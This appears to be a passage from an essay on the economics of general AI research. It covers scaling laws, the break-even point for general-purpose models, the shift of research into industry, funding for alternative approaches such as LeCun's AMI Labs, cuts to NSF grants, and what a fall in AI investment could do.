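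The scaling laws are less solid than they may sound to an investor. In 2022 a DeepMind team showed that Kaplan's recipe made models too large and trained them on too little text. Their model did better than an earlier one four times its size, using the same amount of computing. More importantly, a model's loss does not predict which abilities will appear or whether customers will pay for them. *Do Not Disturb My Circles* (Dubach, 2026) says that OpenAI spent over $500 million on one training run for a model it had meant to call GPT-5, then released it as GPT-4.5 because the result was disappointing.

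A laboratory pursuing general AI can now sell each model while it develops the next, which matters a great deal to an investor who discounts future returns heavily. Suppose general AI is 15 years off and would pay the investor $100. At a discount rate of 30%, that is worth 100/1.3¹⁵, or about $1.95, today. Now suppose the laboratory also pays the investor $5 a year from its products until then. Those payments are worth about $16.30 today, almost 90% of the investment's total value. An investor with very little interest in general AI can therefore still have reason to fund a laboratory that is pursuing it.

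**Many uses for one model.** A developer pays once for a general-purpose model and then a smaller amount to adapt it to each job. Suppose the model costs $1 billion and each adaptation $0.5 million, while a separate narrow system costs $5 million. For *n* uses, the general-purpose model is cheaper when

1,000 + 0.5*n* < 5*n*

in millions of dollars. Each use saves $4.5 million, so the model pays for itself after 1,000/4.5, or about 222 uses.

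| Uses | One general-purpose model | Separate narrow systems |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1.005 billion | $0.05 billion |
| 100 | $1.05 billion | $0.5 billion |
| 222 | $1.11 billion | $1.11 billion |
| 1,000 | $1.5 billion | $5 billion |
| 10,000 | $6 billion | $50 billion |

For most of the history of AI, building a narrow program made more sense than adapting a general model. When DEC wanted a program to configure orders in 1980, there was no general model to adapt, and DEC would have had only one use for it.

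The threshold of 222 uses depends heavily on the assumptions. If the model costs $10 billion, the threshold rises to about 2,222. If narrow systems last five years but the developer has to replace the general model and redo every adaptation each year to keep up with rivals, the five-year comparison in millions of dollars is 5,000 + 2.5*n* against 5*n*, and the threshold is 2,000. Large models also cost more to run than small ones. If that adds $2 million per use to the original comparison, the threshold is 400. A firm with one well-defined task and millions of cases a day may still do better with a narrow system.

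Current laboratories seem to be well past thresholds of this size. Anthropic claims in its prospectus that more than half of the Fortune 500 and over 30% of the world's 2,000 largest companies (more than 600 firms) each brought in at least $100,000 in a year, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). Most of these customers presumably have several uses for the models. Selling access to a model also deals with part of the appropriability problem, because customers find the uses and pay by the word, so the seller doesn't have to be in every business that could use the model.

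### Have returns come to favour generality?

On the more hopeful reading, the market has solved the problem that Arrow and Nelson described, at least for AI. A more general model attracts more customers, their payments fund the next model, and a laboratory that stopped trying to make its systems more general would lose sales to one that continued. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI take over the work of improving AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. If he is right, Anthropic is under commercial pressure to complete a very ambitious piece of research quickly.

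Dubach quotes Hassabis as saying that he would have "left it in the lab for longer" and made more systems like AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. He wanted the last stages of work on general AI to proceed slowly, as physicists work at CERN, even if that took a decade or two longer. So the head of a leading laboratory, who had patient funding and valued it, thinks that commercial pressure brought general AI closer, though he dislikes that it did. He also says that DeepMind had systems roughly equivalent to ChatGPT when ChatGPT came out, but had chosen not to release them.

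AlphaFold is a narrow system, and Hassabis regrets that returns drew people away from useful narrow work and into general-purpose models. His complaint is the reverse of Nilsson's and Minsky's. Dubach agrees and emphasises how cheap AlphaFold was. He puts its final training at under $1 million, though his figures (128 chips for 11 days at $32 an hour per chip) come to about $1.08 million. Neither number includes years of salaries and failed experiments, but after almost any correction AlphaFold would still have cost far less than the single language models on which companies have spent hundreds of millions.

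Customers often buy products that are narrower than the underlying model. Claude Code, a tool for programmers, has driven much of Anthropic's growth, and PYMNTS describes a recent OpenAI model as aimed at work such as invoices and data entry. A laboratory that earns most of its money from programming has a reason to train its models on programming, regardless of the effect on their other abilities. Commercial pressure still favours narrow applications, as it did before, although the systems can now do other things as well.

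Many funders of general-purpose models are not thinking about general AI. Fitzgerald counted mentions of superintelligence in executives' presentations of third-quarter results and found none at Amazon or Google, where executives talked about demand for cloud computing. Meta, by contrast, opened its results with a promise of "personal superintelligence for everyone". Funders who support general research because it currently sells are useful, but they are not committed to it.

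### One method and its products

On the less hopeful reading, the money goes to large neural networks trained on huge amounts of data, and to the products built on them, while other ideas about intelligence get what is left. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos made an early case for this in *A Narrowing of AI Research?* (2020), which found that the topics of AI papers stopped growing more diverse in the 2010s, even as the number of papers soared. Researchers at private companies worked on a narrower range of topics than those at universities, concentrated on methods that need a lot of data and computing, and had more influence. The study came out before ChatGPT, so the boom that followed ChatGPT can't have caused the narrowing.

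*The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023), by Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, reported that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. It also reported that about 70% of new AI PhDs in North America went to industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Stanford University's AI Index found that industry produced nearly 90% of notable models in 2024. Dubach cites the Index's figure of 70% for the PhDs of 2023, so the share going to industry seems to have levelled off at about 70%.

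Companies also publish less of their research than they used to. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training data and computing use from its 2023 report on the model, citing competition and safety. In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had started to delay commercially valuable papers on generative AI by six months. Secrecy lets a company keep more of the value of a discovery, which encourages it to pay for research, but it also stops others from building on the result. If Google had kept the Transformer secret in 2017, OpenAI could not have made GPT from it a year later. Some private research spending may therefore be paying several laboratories to discover the same things separately.

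Concentrating investment on one method would do little harm if that method were clearly sufficient to produce general AI. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, published a survey with 475 respondents. Of those who gave an opinion, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general AI. Ticong (2025), in *Billions of Dollars Down the Drain?*, reports this under the headline claim that 76% of AI researchers consider AGI an "unrealistic goal". That claim is much stronger than the survey result, because someone can think general AI is quite close and still expect it to need a new idea.

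Events since then have made the survey harder for either side to cite as evidence. GPT-6 Astra nearly finished a test designed to defeat such models. But developers built today's systems both by scaling up the ones that existed when researchers answered and by training them through trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check. Hassabis, who had thought that one to three more breakthroughs might be necessary, now says that Transformers with some of this training were enough for language. Whether that counts as "scaling current approaches" is partly subjective. A respondent who ticked "unlikely" could claim to have been right about the method, though probably not about how far there was to go. In the Cybernews poll of October 2026, 52% still said that general AI needed a fundamental breakthrough. The poll used a different question and a much smaller sample, so the lower figure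 is only weak evidence that opinion has shifted.

Yann LeCun is the best-known researcher who thinks investors are funding the wrong approach. He argues that text contains too little information about the physical world. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and, by his estimate, has taken in roughly as much visual data as the largest language models are trained on, about 10¹⁴ bytes. The child has also learned things people rarely write down, such as that unsupported objects fall. LeCun wants machines to learn a model of the world mostly from video. A system that predicts every pixel of the next frame wastes computation on details such as the movement of leaves, so his design, the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture, predicts only an abstract description of what comes next.

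LeCun's diagnosis fits the continuing weakness of machines at physical tasks. It fits their progress at intellectual tasks much less well, and those are the tasks that matter for general AI in the sense used here. But a sensible funder could still support his approach if they thought he had a modest chance of being right and that the approach was getting less than its share of funding.

### Are the alternatives short of money?

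LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to start AMI Labs, which raised about $1 billion in March 2026 without a product. David Silver, who led the work on DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, started a company to develop AI that learns from experience instead of human text. In early 2026 the press reported that he was raising about $1 billion. Javaheri's 2024 list includes World Labs, which builds models of three-dimensional space and had raised $230 million, and Symbolica, which works on more structured forms of reasoning and had raised $35 million.

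AMI Labs began with about 17 times what DeepMind raised before Google bought it. LeCun's idea is well funded compared with any earlier unfashionable idea in AI, but poorly funded compared with the leading laboratories. Its $1 billion was about 0.3% of the venture money invested in the quarter when AMI raised it. The gap with the leading laboratories matters more if a new method cannot be shown to work on a small scale. The Transformer's advantage on translation was clear with eight graphics chips, but neural networks in general looked mediocre for decades until they had enough data and computing power. If LeCun's method also needs large scale, $1 billion may buy an inconclusive result, which investors may take for a failure.

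All of these founders are also famous. A young, little-known researcher with an equally good idea is more likely to depend on public grants, which are small and uncertain. According to AI Impacts, the division of the US National Science Foundation (NSF) that covers AI, along with robotics and other topics, spent $151 million in 2009 and $195 million in 2015. AI start-ups raised about 26 times the division's 2015 spending in 2016. Dubach puts all federal spending on AI research at about $3.3 billion a year, equal to a little over a day and a half of the four big companies' capital spending. His comparison is partly unfair because it sets research budgets against spending on data centres, but the companies' research budgets are also very large.

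The White House has proposed cutting the NSF's budget to about $4 billion for 2027. Cummings, writing for a company that sells software to grant applicants, gives the 2026 budget as $8.75 billion, so the cut would be about 54%. Congress rejected most of a similar-sized cut that the White House proposed for 2026. The damage so far has come from the government's termination of 1,752 NSF grants in 2025. These were worth $1.4 billion, although the largest share, $888 million, was for science education.

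Other agencies have done better. The Department of Energy's Office of Science received a 2% increase for 2026, to $8.4 billion, and has offered $293 million for projects that use AI in science. Most of that will apply existing methods to physics or materials, so it does little to develop alternatives to them. DARPA still funds some alternatives. Its CLARA programme offers up to $2 million for work that combines learning with logical reasoning, roughly what critics of pure neural networks have been asking for since the 1990s. That would fund a university group for several years, which is enough to develop an idea but not to test it at the scale of today's largest models. OpenAI's disappointing training run cost at least 250 times as much, by Dubach's figure.

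### What a fall in investment could do

Revenue is the weakest part of the boom. In April 2026 Dubach cited an estimate by David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia that AI needed $600 billion a year in revenue to justify the spending on infrastructure. Dubach put the actual figure at perhaps $80–120 billion. By the third quarter OpenAI and Anthropic alone were bringing in revenue at a rate of about $108 billion a year, if OpenAI's reported figure is right. But the four big companies had also raised their spending plans by then, so the gap is probably still large.

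Investors are already uneasy. When the third-quarter results for 2026 came out, the largest technology companies lost nearly $900 billion of market value, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. In the first nine months of the year, the four big spenders spent $496.7 billion on property and equipment, almost all of the $498 billion their operations brought in, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026), an article on a Turkish financial site. A year earlier they had $144 billion left over. Together with the software company Oracle, they issued $218 billion of bonds in the same nine months, and Bank of America expects the big cloud companies to spend up to $1.16 trillion in 2027 (LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026)).

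A fall in investment would hit some laboratories harder than others. Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments in June. It has since raised about $79 billion by selling its own shares in its stock-market listing, and $26 billion from a group that included Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Its operating losses are a few hundred million dollars a quarter, so it could pay its researchers for a long time. But Mowshowitz counts about $800 billion of commitments to buy computing, more than three times these funds combined, so Anthropic is relying on future sales to meet them. If the reports are right, OpenAI loses more than $10 billion a quarter and has to keep raising money. Several of Anthropic's new shareholders also sell it chips or computing, so a bad year for Anthropic would reduce their sales as well as the value of their shares.

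A cut in spending would probably first hurt new laboratories that use other methods and have no products, because they depend entirely on patient investors, who become scarce when markets fall. Established laboratories have customers, so the cut could leave the field more concentrated on one method than it is now.

After a crash, the equipment would survive for a while. Google says that about 65% of its technical investment in the third quarter went on servers and networking, which generally last six years, and the rest on data centres, which last between seven and 40. Researchers might be able to rent computing very cheaply for a few years, and people with unusual ideas would benefit most because they can least afford it today. But researchers would still need salaries. In the late 1980s, federal spending on AI kept rising while the Lisp machine makers and expert-system firms failed. But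 if Congress accepted the proposed cut to the NSF and private investment fell in the same year, university researchers would lose both sources of support.
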